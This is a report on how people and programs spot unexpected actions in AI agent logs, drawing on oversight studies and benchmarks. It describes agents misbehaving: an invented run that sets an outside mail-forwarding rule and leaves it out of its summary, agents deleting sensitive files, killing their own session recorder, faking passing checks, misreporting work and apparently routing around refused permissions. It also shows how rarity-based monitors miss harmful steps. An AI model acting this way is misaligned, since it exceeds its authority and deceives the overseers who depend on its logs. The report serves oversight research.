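# Detecting unexpected actions in AI agent logs: what people notice in visual traces and what they miss

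## What does an agent's action trace record, and what counts as unexpected?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening web pages, running commands or sending messages. It is built around a language model, which only produces text. The surrounding software gives the model a set of tools, runs the tools it calls, and feeds back the results so that it can choose the next action. Agents make mistakes and sometimes do things nobody asked for, so many products record the agent's actions and show some of that record to the user. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) points out that even users who can stop or correct an agent have to find the problem first.

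A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final answer. A step is one action in the run and whatever it returned. A log is the complete stored record of a run, which AI laboratories often call a transcript. A reviewer is anyone who inspects a log, whether the user who set the task or a specialist.

### What the log holds

An agent's log opens with the instruction. The model then writes some text, often including reasoning about what to do next (its chain of thought), and a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments (the values the tool needs). The software runs the tool and stores the result with a timestamp. The cycle of model output and tool results repeats until the model writes a final answer. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation, gives a short example in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and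 framework spans*. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool with "Paris" as the location, the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model reports this to the user.

Real logs are longer and contain more kinds of entries. In *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, Kawamoto, Higo and Kula use logs from a coding agent called Pi. These logs contain the model's messages, tool calls, typed commands, results, timestamps and counts of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). An agent that operates a browser may also leave screenshots.

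This example run is invented and much shorter than most. An office manager gives an agent access to the firm's files and mailbox and types, "Total the March invoices and email the total to our accountant."

1. The agent lists the folder of March invoices. The result shows five files.
2. It opens the first invoice: 1,200 with tax, 1,000 without.
3. It opens the second: 840 with tax, 700 without.
4. It opens the third, a scanned page that takes 50 seconds to load where the others take about one: 2,460 with tax, 2,050 without.
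5. It opens the fourth: 660 with tax, 550 without.
6. It enters 1,200, 840, 2,640 and 660 into a calculator. The result is 5,340.
7. It searches the address book for the accountant and finds one address.
8. It emails that address to say that the March invoices total 5,340. The mail system confirms that the message has gone.
9. It creates a mailbox rule that forwards all incoming mail to an address outside the firm. The mail system confirms the rule.
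10. It writes its final answer: "I have totalled the March invoices and emailed the figure to your accountant."

Logging software commonly stores a run like this as nested units called spans. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a span as a unit of work with a name, start and end times, attributes, and the identifier of the larger span that contains it. One span would cover the whole invoice run, and each tool call would be a smaller span inside it. A program can use the times and identifiers to reconstruct the order of events and which spans contained which.

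Each span also has a status. "Error" means something failed. "Unset", the default, means the operation finished without an error, and a developer can manually set "Ok" to confirm that it succeeded. The status doesn't record whether a person wanted the operation, so the forwarding rule at step 9, which completed normally, would have the same status as the email at step 8.

How much a reviewer can learn from a span depends on its attributes, which are sparse by default. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call, and it requires the type of any error that ended the operation. Arguments, results, the instruction and the model's messages are optional, and a developer has to switch them on, because this material is often large and sensitive, and storing it may be expensive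 or conflict with privacy rules. The document suggests recording everything only where volume is manageable and privacy rules permit, such as when testing a product before release. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span.

These reasons are sensible, but the default leaves out much of what a reviewer needs. For step 9, the trace would record only that a rule-creating tool ran at a certain second and did not fail. It would omit the outside address and the instruction against which to judge the rule. Some tool use may not be recorded at all. Automatic recording does not cover every tool, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add recording for the rest by hand. If nobody does, the agent's use of that tool may leave no span. The format has not settled either. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*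 (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026, still under the label "Development", and had made no official release from it by August 21.

### From the log to the trace

Most users never open the log and instead see a selection from it, arranged on a screen. The word "trace" has two meanings. OpenTelemetry's documentation uses it for the whole tree of spans, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use it for the information a product shows the user. Because this report is about what people notice, it uses "trace" in the second sense and "log" for everything stored.

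Their own research concerns Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace contains the planned steps, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Clicking an icon beside an action shows the matching screenshot. The interface takes screenshots at regular intervals, so it may miss something that appears and disappears between two of them.

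Tools often use fixed rules to turn raw log entries into a display. Kawamoto and colleagues sort a coding agent's commands into finding files, reading, writing and executing, and draw each group on a timeline. Their rules mostly match the command itself, so a saved Python script that deleted files would count as execution, not writing, because the command that starts it is "python". In *AgentSeer*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use a rule-based program, which converts spans into a graph of actions. Labels assigned by such rules can mislead, so it helps that both tools let the reviewer open an item and read the detail underneath.

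Most traces also mix two kinds of material that look much alike on the screen. The surrounding software records some of it as each action happens, including which tool ran, its arguments, the time and the result. The model writes the rest about its own work, including its reasoning and its final answer. In the invoice run, step 9 is a software record and good evidence that a forwarding rule now exists. Step 10 is the model's summary of the run, which could pass as true on a generous reading of "totalled" but doesn't mention the rule.

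A stored web page proves that the agent received that page, but the page's content may be wrong. The model's text can also be wrong about the run itself. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built trial displays by hand, they marked a requirement as complete if Magentic-UI's trace listed it as complete, even when the agent had not completed it, because a display generated from the trace would have repeated the mistake. How often reasoning text misleads is a separate research question.

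### Four kinds of unexpected activity

Unexpected activity is any action or omission that the person who set the task did not intend or authorise. The invoice run contains four kinds, and a reviewer has to look for each differently.

The most obvious case is a wrong result. The agent typed 2,640 for the third invoice instead of 2,460, so its total for the four invoices it read was 5,340 instead of 5,160. Both invoice amounts are in the log, so anyone who compares step 4 with step 6 can find the error.

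An unstated assumption is harder to see. The manager did not say whether to include tax, and the agent included it. That may or may not be what the accountant needs, but nothing in the log contradicts the choice, so a reviewer has to realise that the agent made one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues distinguish requirements, which one can list before the run starts, from assumptions, which affect the answer but are difficult to foresee. For example, setting a search for a Friday train fare to Friday is a requirement, while pricing a museum membership as if the family will bring no guests relies on an assumption.

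The forwarding rule is outside the task's scope. It does not affect the total or the email, so a reviewer who checks only whether the accountant received the right figure will miss it. An action is in scope if the task reasonably requires it, even if the instruction does not mention it. The manager mentioned neither the forwarding rule nor the address book, but using the address book in step 7 is in scope because the agent needed an address to send the email. The log does not record what the task reasonably requires, so the reviewer has to judge that.

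The last kind of unexpected behavior is skipping a necessary step. For example, the agent listed five invoices but opened only four. An omission produces no log entry, so the reviewer has to know what should be there and notice that it is missing. Kawamoto and colleagues describe a common case, in which a coding agent edits a program without running any tests afterwards, and say it is difficult to notice in a raw log.

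These kinds can overlap. The unopened invoice also makes the total wrong, and the total would still be wrong if the typing mistake were corrected. All four are silent defects in this run, meaning faults that produce no error message or failed check, so a reviewer who looked only for red error marks would miss them.

### Why "rare" does not mean "unwanted"

One shortcut for finding unexpected actions is to look for unusual ones. Statisticians and computer scientists have long studied this problem as anomaly detection. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines an anomaly as a pattern that does not conform to a well-defined notion of normal behaviour, and divides anomalies into three types that remain standard.

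A *point anomaly* is a single event that stands out from all the rest of the data. One example is a card payment far larger than the cardholder normally makes. In the invoice run, step 4 is a point anomaly because the file took 50 seconds to open, while the others took about one second each.

A *contextual anomaly* is unusual only in its setting. If someone usually spends $100 a week on shopping, spending $1,000 is normal in the week of Christmas but anomalous in July. The forwarding rule at step 9 can also be a contextual anomaly. An identical rule would have been ordinary if the manager had asked the agent to redirect the mail to a colleague's outside address during a holiday. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) states that somebody has to define the context before a program can find such a case. For an agent, the obvious context is the instruction, which OpenTelemetry's default settings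 leave out.

A *collective anomaly* is a set of events that are individually normal but odd together. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory), followed by a remote login and then a file transfer. In that order, the three events amount to a typical break-in and data theft, although each also occurs innocently elsewhere in the same sequence of computer events. In the invoice run, listing five files is normal and so is opening a file, but listing five, opening only four and then giving a total is odd. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) still uses these types, but it classes contextual anomalies as point anomalies and mentions that some researchers merge the contextual and collective types, since both depend on what happens before and after.

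The slow file is an anomaly, but it is harmless. The tax decision may be unwanted without being an anomaly. If this agent includes tax every time it totals invoices, comparing its runs will not reveal the decision, and the figure may still not be what the manager wanted. Comparing an event with others shows whether it is rare, but not whether it matches what a particular person asked for. If an agent set up an outside forwarding rule in every run, the rule would be statistically normal, and the manager would have more reason to object.

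Chandola and colleagues describe two difficulties that make anomalies a less reliable sign of faults. People who act maliciously often adapt so that their actions look normal. Normal behaviour also changes over time, so an agent's first use of a newly installed tool will look strange even though its owner installed the tool for that purpose. An anomaly is a reason to look at a step, but deciding whether the step is a fault requires checking it against the agent's instruction and using some judgement.

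### Hits, misses, false alarms and the base rate

A *hit* is a real fault that the reviewer flags, a *miss* is a real fault that the reviewer doesn't flag, and a *false alarm* is a sound action that the reviewer flags as a fault. In the invoice run, flagging the forwarding rule would be a hit, not flagging it would be a miss, and flagging the slow scan would be a false alarm. The *base rate* is the share of all runs, or of all steps, that contain a real fault, and it doesn't depend on the reviewer.

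The base rate of faults strongly affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a fault, a base rate of 1 percent. A reviewer flags 8 of those 10 and also flags 30 of the 990 sound runs, a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. Only 8 of the 38 flagged runs, about one in five, are faulty. If only one run in 1,000 were faulty and the reviewer were equally accurate, about one flag in forty would be correct. Chandola and colleagues make the same point about network security, where records number in the millions and a few percent of false alarms can overwhelm an analyst.

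A reviewer's score also depends on whether one counts runs or steps. A reviewer who flagged the invoice run because of the slow scan, and never noticed the forwarding rule, would score a hit if the count is by run, but one false alarm and at least one miss if it is by step. Counting by step also works poorly for the fifth invoice, because there is no step to flag.

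## Which signs in a trace point to unexpected activity?

A reviewer looking for silent defects has to rely on indirect signs. Every sign described here also has harmless causes, so a sign is useful only if its worrying causes are common enough to justify stopping to investigate.

### Actions that go beyond the task

The clearest sign is a file, account, website or person that the task gave the agent no reason to touch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with ordinary requests. In one test, the user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and a third looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four agent products deleted that third file.

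A coding agent has to open files to learn which ones matter, so Qu and colleagues count an unauthorised action only if it changes something or reads from a place they had listed in advance as sensitive, such as stored keys or command history. A reviewer could use the same rule. Across about 7,500 runs, the share with at least one such action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the model. *SNARE* (2026), which uses similar tests, reports 19.51%. Both sets of tests contain bait, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. When Qu and colleagues removed a passage from the request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0% to 17.1%.

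Changed permissions and new credentials deserve a separate look because they remain in place after the run ends. In a log they appear as a new access key, an added account, a shared link, a file made accessible to more users, or a forwarding rule like the one in the invoice run. Legitimate work produces the same entries. For example, an agent that publishes a website needs a key for the server, and one that writes a script often has to make it executable before running it.

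It is hard to tell which permissions a task needs, even before the run starts. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various programs could identify unneeded capabilities in 1,187 agent configurations. It scored the answers with F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the unneeded capabilities and raises few false alarms (1 is perfect). The best method, a language model, scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for simply flagging every capability.

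Irreversible and outward-facing actions include deleting the only copy of a file, overwriting a database, sending a message, publishing a page and making a payment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,518 runs of software, terminal and scientific tasks and found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the tasks required. Of these, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent had not acknowledged any risk. One agent killed the process that was recording its own session, and the run still counted as solved. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The count is rough because two language models made these judgements, and they disagreed more about unsafe actions than in the rest of the study.

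Agents routinely delete temporary files and overwrite drafts, and sometimes sending a message is the whole task. To judge whether such an action is unexpected, it helps to check whether another copy of the file exists or whether the user asked for the message to go to that recipient.

To spot a workaround after a refusal, a reviewer has to look at at least two steps in the log. First a command is blocked or a login is rejected, and then the agent gets the same result another way, perhaps with a different tool or somebody else's key. The agent may have bypassed a limit that a person set on purpose. But the pattern looks much the same when a download site is down and the agent uses a mirror, so the reviewer has to work out whether the obstacle was a rule or a malfunction.

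Even a malfunction can lead to harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. This run also counted as solved.

### Loops, errors and unusual size

The easiest signs to see are probably loops, where the same command keeps repeating, and bursts of errors, where several steps in a row fail. *TrajAD* (2026) points out that programs that check each action in isolation miss loops, because the fault lies in the sequence. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists loops among the bad patterns that earlier researchers found repeatedly in 120 runs.

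Careful work can be repetitive too. One of the coding runs that Kawamoto and colleagues plotted alternates between editing and testing, as most developers would want.

An error burst is also more likely to be the result of an earlier fault than the original fault. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to sort 6,967 mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. A second model agreed only moderately with the sorting (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only 35% of the faulty actions (most commonly invalid commands and repeated actions) were fresh, compared with 69% of the reasoning mistakes. In software tasks labeled by humans, the step after a correct step was wrong 3.0% of the time, and the step after a wrong one was wrong 40.4% of the time. A reviewer who finds a burst should therefore read backwards from it to look for the original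 fault.

Unusual duration or volume could mean that the agent is stuck, has strayed from the task or is copying a lot of data, but it could also mean that a file is large. Kawamoto and colleagues looked at two attempts to fix the same bug that both used many tokens. In one, the agent kept reconsidering how to fix it, and in the other, it had opened large files. The researchers did not treat either as proof of an error.

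A short run can also be a sign of failure. In the 376 coding runs that Zhao and colleagues took from the SWE-Gym collection, the failed runs were shorter than the successful ones. In 660 runs from tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, length did little to predict failure. A rule like "look at the longest runs" would have sent reviewers to the wrong runs in SWE-Gym and helped little in tau-bench.

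### Contradictions and gaps

One sign is a contradiction between what the agent claims and what the log records, as when the agent reports that all tests pass but the last logged test result is a failure. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something or corrected the agent. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check.

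Some contradictions are only apparent. The failed test may date from before the repair, or the agent may have used a tool that the software doesn't record, which leaves a true claim without support. A correct last step is weak evidence that a run went well. Human annotators had labelled the last step correct in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs.

Missing steps are the hardest sign to see, but comparing several runs of the same task can reveal them. Kawamoto and colleagues ran one agent ten times on the same bug in a photo application and compared two of the attempts closely. Both edited similar parts of the program, but one ran tests after its edits and the other ran none. The lack of tests is a reason to check the second repair, but it doesn't prove the repair was wrong. Sometimes no relevant test exists, or the change is too small to need one. The researchers did not assess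 whether either attempt fixed the bug.

### How a rarity score works, and where it fails

Comparing runs is something a program can do. The simplest method counts what happened at the same point in past runs and gives each possible next step a score for how surprising it would be:

surprise = −log₂(probability)

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means the step is half as likely. Here are invented counts for 1,000 past runs in which an agent had just sent an email.

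| Next step | Times seen | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 700 | 0.700 | 0.5 bits |
| Check the sent folder | 298 | 0.298 | 1.7 bits |
| Create a forwarding rule | 2 | 0.002 | 9.0 bits |

The forwarding rule stands out, as it should. But suppose the firm has just installed a calendar tool, and the manager asks the agent to email the accountant and then enter a deadline in the calendar. No past run contains a calendar entry, so this step has zero probability and infinite surprise. Programs often add one to every count to avoid this. The harmless calendar entry then scores 10.0 bits, which still ranks it above the harmful forwarding rule at 8.4 bits.

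The score can also miss harm. Suppose an agent lists a folder, opens the payroll file, pastes its contents into an email and sends it to a stranger. In past runs, agents opened that file after listing the folder a quarter of the time (2 bits), pasted a file's contents into an email half the time (1 bit), and sent the email nine times in ten (0.15 bits). The total is about 3.2 bits, far below the score for the forwarding rule alone. Every step is common, and the score doesn't account for the recipient or the instruction, which determine the harm.

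A program could judge each step against a longer stretch of the run, but it would soon have too few past examples for comparison. Ten common steps can form 1,000 different three-step sequences, which leaves about one past run for each sequence.

Tests on real logs support this. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a first attempt that represented the meaning of each step as a list of numbers, averaged the lists across each run and looked for outliers. F1 stayed below 0.70 because averaging diluted the odd step. Comparing each run with its task raised F1 to about 0.82, but the method still ignored the order of steps and worked poorly on logs in a different format. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions a detector that scores above 0.94, but it needs labelled templates of normal behaviour for each scenario, which a person who sets a new task every day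 doesn't have.

Zhao and colleagues gave a standard outlier detector only the size of each run and counts of its events. They measured how often a failed run scored as more unusual than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.765 on the SWE-Gym runs. On tau-bench, no method they tried, including those trained on labelled failures, scored above 0.665.

### Errors that agents correct unaided

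An agent may correct a visible error without help, so an error, like a rare action, isn't always a reason to raise an alarm. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after such errors if nobody steps in. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs by agents that operate desktop applications and websites, with 1,403 marked errors. In one run, an agent looking up a flight types "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognises the problem on the next step and reopens the airline's site three steps later.

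Two language models independently marked where each error began, where the agent noticed it and where it recovered. They also had to specify what observable state would prove each error was gone. Three researchers then checked every label. When the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and settled the label by discussion. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, which may have swayed them, and the dataset could easily be missing errors that both models overlooked.

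Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. The recovery rate was 54.8% in the desktop set and 32.8% in the web set. Within the desktop set, it ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Recovery took a median of two steps in the desktop set and three in the web set, though the slowest took 78.

Duan and colleagues do not report recovery rates for each kind of error, so a reviewer can't use ReInBench to decide which kinds, such as typing in the wrong field or misreading the task, are safe to ignore. The closest evidence is that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Some types may also be easier to fix, since every same-type pair involves a type the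 agent has already fixed once.

If every visible error had raised an alarm in these runs, about half the alarms would have been unnecessary. Waiting two steps first would have avoided at least a quarter of the alarms in the desktop set. This is a good reason to wait after a wrong click, but not after a sent message or a deleted file, because "recovery" in ReInBench means that the agent got past the error, which it can do even when the error has already caused damage.

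Agents can recover from errors and still fail the task. When they fixed every marked error, they completed the task in 60% of runs. When they fixed only some, they completed it in 18.0%, about the same as when they fixed none (20.6%).

Errors that will persist can be predicted, but not reliably. A program that Duan and colleagues trained to do this caught 59% to 75% of them, depending on which model ran the agent.

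### Finding the step that sent the run wrong

Visible problems often appear after the mistake that caused them, so someone has to trace them back to it. Several recent datasets test whether language models can do this. Annotators mark the step where a failed run first went wrong, and the model has to identify that step from the log.

TRAVERSE, which Rahman and colleagues built from 1,423 real runs, is probably the most demanding of these tests on long runs. Their annotators agreed well on which step came first (a kappa of 0.73). The best of six leading models found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. If answers within three steps count, the best scores rise to about half. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests that some one-step misses in its own tests may occur because some models name the result that exposed the error instead of the decision that caused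 it.

Newer models do better on Who&When, an easier test of 126 failed runs that average about nine steps. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 45% to 50% of these runs.

Planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to pick out the faulty step. The program was right 90.9% of the time on a dataset with planted faults and 27.1% of the time on one with natural faults. The natural runs were also longer and provided far fewer training examples, so planting may not explain the whole gap. But planted faults can carry marks of how they were made. Zhao and colleagues planted some faults and did not count the results as evidence, partly because a trivial program could detect the marks left by one kind of edit.

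| Dataset | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Best exact-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVERSE, software | 306 | about 28 | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| TRAVERSE, terminal | 541 | about 33 | 32.3% (GPT-5.5) |
| TRAVERSE, science | 38 | about 10 | 63.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| Who&When, 126-run subset | 126 | about 9 | 45–50% (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5) |
| TraceElephant, natural faults | 218 | about 27 | 27.1% (RecordRoute) |
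| Who&When Pro, planted faults | 6,257 | about 6 | 90.9% (RecordRoute) |

Faults in an agent's memory can cause errors much later. For example, an agent may store a user's preference correctly, overwrite it by mistake weeks later and give a wrong answer long after that. In *MEMTRACE*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 160 such failures and found that a chronological log hides them because it doesn't connect the answer to the earlier overwriting. GPT-5.4 identified the faulty operation in 18.75% of cases when given the whole log at once, and in 46.25% when it could search the log.

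Real logs may be harder than these figures suggest, because dataset builders tend to remove the most ambiguous cases. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one error in 67.7% of 2,790 runs by research agents, then kept 1,000 runs in which the evidence was clear and contained in the log. Runs can also be much longer. The coding runs in the dataset that accompanies *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) average 119.7 steps. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, things went wrong gradually, with no decisive step.

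Models are better at detecting that a run failed than at locating the failure, but they still make many mistakes. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 55% of the sound runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the sound runs but caught just 32% of the failures. About half of these runs had failed. If failures were rarer, an even larger share of the flags would be false.

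### Which signs to check first

None of these studies measures hits and false alarms for all the signs on the same logs, so any ranking is partly judgement. Developers' complaints in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied are the best guide to how often each sign occurs. Agents had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% of the episodes, misreported their work in 22.58%, gone beyond the request in 10.20% and issued malformed commands in 2.87%. These figures leave out whatever developers failed to notice. They are also a poor measure of severity, since about 90% of the episodes took extra effort and reduced trust but caused no irreversible damage.

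A reasonable order would be:

1. Actions that break an instruction or fall outside the task, especially if they are irreversible or give somebody lasting access. The complaints and the 65 unsafe actions support this, but nobody in these studies measured permission changes separately, so their place here is expert judgement.
2. Claims that the record contradicts. They are common in the complaints, and a reviewer can check many of them by comparing two entries.
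3. Workarounds after a refusal. This is judgement alone. Tang and colleagues have no separate category for them, and the case for ranking them high is that they may reveal a deliberately bypassed limit.
4. Missing checks. The direct evidence is little more than one pair of coding runs, though Rahman and colleagues also found that mistakes late in a run often involve checking the work wrongly or declaring it finished.
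5. Loops and bursts of errors. They are easy to see, but many are consequences of an earlier mistake, and agents in ReInBench fixed about half of their errors unaided.
6. Unusual duration, volume or rarity. These predicted failure fairly well in one dataset and poorly in another.

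## How often do people notice when an agent goes wrong?

The signs in a trace help only if somebody looks at the trace. In two interview studies from 2026, software developers described how they check their agents' work. Three small experiments measured how often people let something wrong through.

### How developers say they check

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 16 of whom used coding agents several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent at work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning during a run, and the few who looked at the action log or the reasoning only glanced at it. Some became suspicious when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for many turns, though both are weak signs that something has gone wrong.

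The researchers suspect this has to do with task size. The developers split their work into small pieces before handing it over, so most runs were short and there was little to watch. Correcting an agent partway through didn't help much either. One developer found that it rarely got back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

Review after the run was the kind of checking the developers talked about most. How carefully they did it depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used in these reviews:

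- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes, and expected any problem to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

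All of these shortcuts save time, and the developers had reason to want that. The agent wrote a lot of code, they found it harder to read than their own, and after each correction they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. But in the invoice run, someone using the first three shortcuts could easily have missed the forwarding rule, because the plan would have looked fine, no action failed, and the final answer didn't mention the rule.

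Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a wider group in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewing 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115 others. The first two rows below are shares of all 115 respondents, and the rest are shares of the 107 who went on to the questions about permissions.

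| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Review the agent's changes by hand | 73.9% |
| Check its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions | 67.0% |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result once it has finished | 52.3% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |
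| Sometimes cut short or skip reading its reasoning | 42.1% |

The 69.2% of survey respondents who said they interrupt a running agent can be reconciled with the earlier finding that developers rarely watch, because people can step in when they happen to notice something. Only about a quarter of respondents said they watched which files the agent read. Respondents may also have described themselves too favourably. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agents' behaviour only partly or not at all, compared with about a quarter of the survey respondents.

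People also check less as they get used to an agent or run short of time. In the survey, 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing the code and shipping it without reading any of it.

### Permission requests

Only 47.7% of the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, even though a request stops the agent and shows the user a single action, which ought to be easier to check than a long trace. A third (33.6%) said they skimmed the requests, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% looked harder at requests they had not expected.

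Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't measure how often people miss a bad action. They also cite a more worrying result from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

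People who refuse an agent's request may not be able to tell whether it then stays within their limits. One interviewee was using the coding agent Codex in a mode in which it was supposed to ask for permission, and turned down several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals, which was the right sign to notice, but could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had set.

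### The pizza order and the aquarium tickets

Interviews and surveys can't show how many mistakes people overlook. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer in the first of their three studies of Magentic-UI, the interface for supervising a browsing agent. They gave 12 employees of a large technology firm an hour with it. All 12 knew about agents, but none had used Magentic-UI before. Each participant ran three tasks at the same time:

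- Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart.
- Find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site and save them in an alphabetical file.
- Work out how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium with annual passes instead of daily tickets, if they went four times in a year.

Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Some attempts ran out of time or hit technical errors. Among the attempts that finished, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza order, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium tickets.

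These numbers measure how often the person and the agent failed together, not how often the person missed a mistake. A participant could notice a mistake but fail to fix it, or decide it didn't matter. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough".

In the one failed pizza order, the participant did not notice the agent's mistake. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, and believed it. The cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI shows the browser beside the text while the agent is using it, so the participant could have checked the log against the cart.

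In the aquarium task, the agent's most common mistake was estimating the youth price when it could not find it. This happened to six participants. Three noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. The best available estimate is that people catch this sort of mistake half the time, but with only six people it is very rough, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%.

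Other assumptions were even easier to overlook. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The ticket price also varied by day. Three participants noticed this, and each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count would have found more errors.

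How participants checked the agent's work helps explain these misses. Four of the 12 concentrated on the final result instead of the trace, and four more looked further only if something in the result seemed wrong. An invented ticket price looks much like a real one, so nothing in the answer would have prompted them to look. Three participants had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check. One of them noticed that the agent was not on the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

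Nine of the 12 participants complained that the reasoning, screenshots and plans in the trace were too long, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Running three tasks at once probably made things worse, but eight participants said they would want to do other work while the agent ran, so the added burden was realistic. The researchers tried other displays in their two later studies.

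### Silent defects in an agent's code

Participants in the Magentic-UI study ran the agent live, so they did not all face the same mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) avoided this by deciding in advance what the agent would get wrong. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task, such as one that adds up a member's charges and refunds.

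Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before they could move on, they had to run a set of built-in checks, and the code had to pass. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

There were three conditions, and each participant met each of them twice:

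- **No defect.** The agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- **Silent defect.** The code broke one of the requirements or failed in an unusual case, but it still passed the checks.
- **Visible failure.** The code was wrong and failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

The participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. They could not overlook the visible failures in the same way, because the failed checks stopped them from moving on.

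This experiment tested how people review an agent's code, not how they read a long action trace. The participants had one function to inspect, a written list of requirements and a way to test the code. Someone reviewing the invoice run would have no way to test it and would have to work out most of the requirements alone. But some faults in a trace are more obvious than these defects. Anyone who reads the line with a forwarding rule to an outside address will find it more suspicious than a wrong comparison sign, which looks like ordinary code.

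### Where the checking broke down

Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones in 65 of the 71 tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the messages, tests and edits in each task to find out where the other 43 attempts had failed.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the built-in checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the real fault | 5 |
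| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| **Unresolved in total** | **43** |

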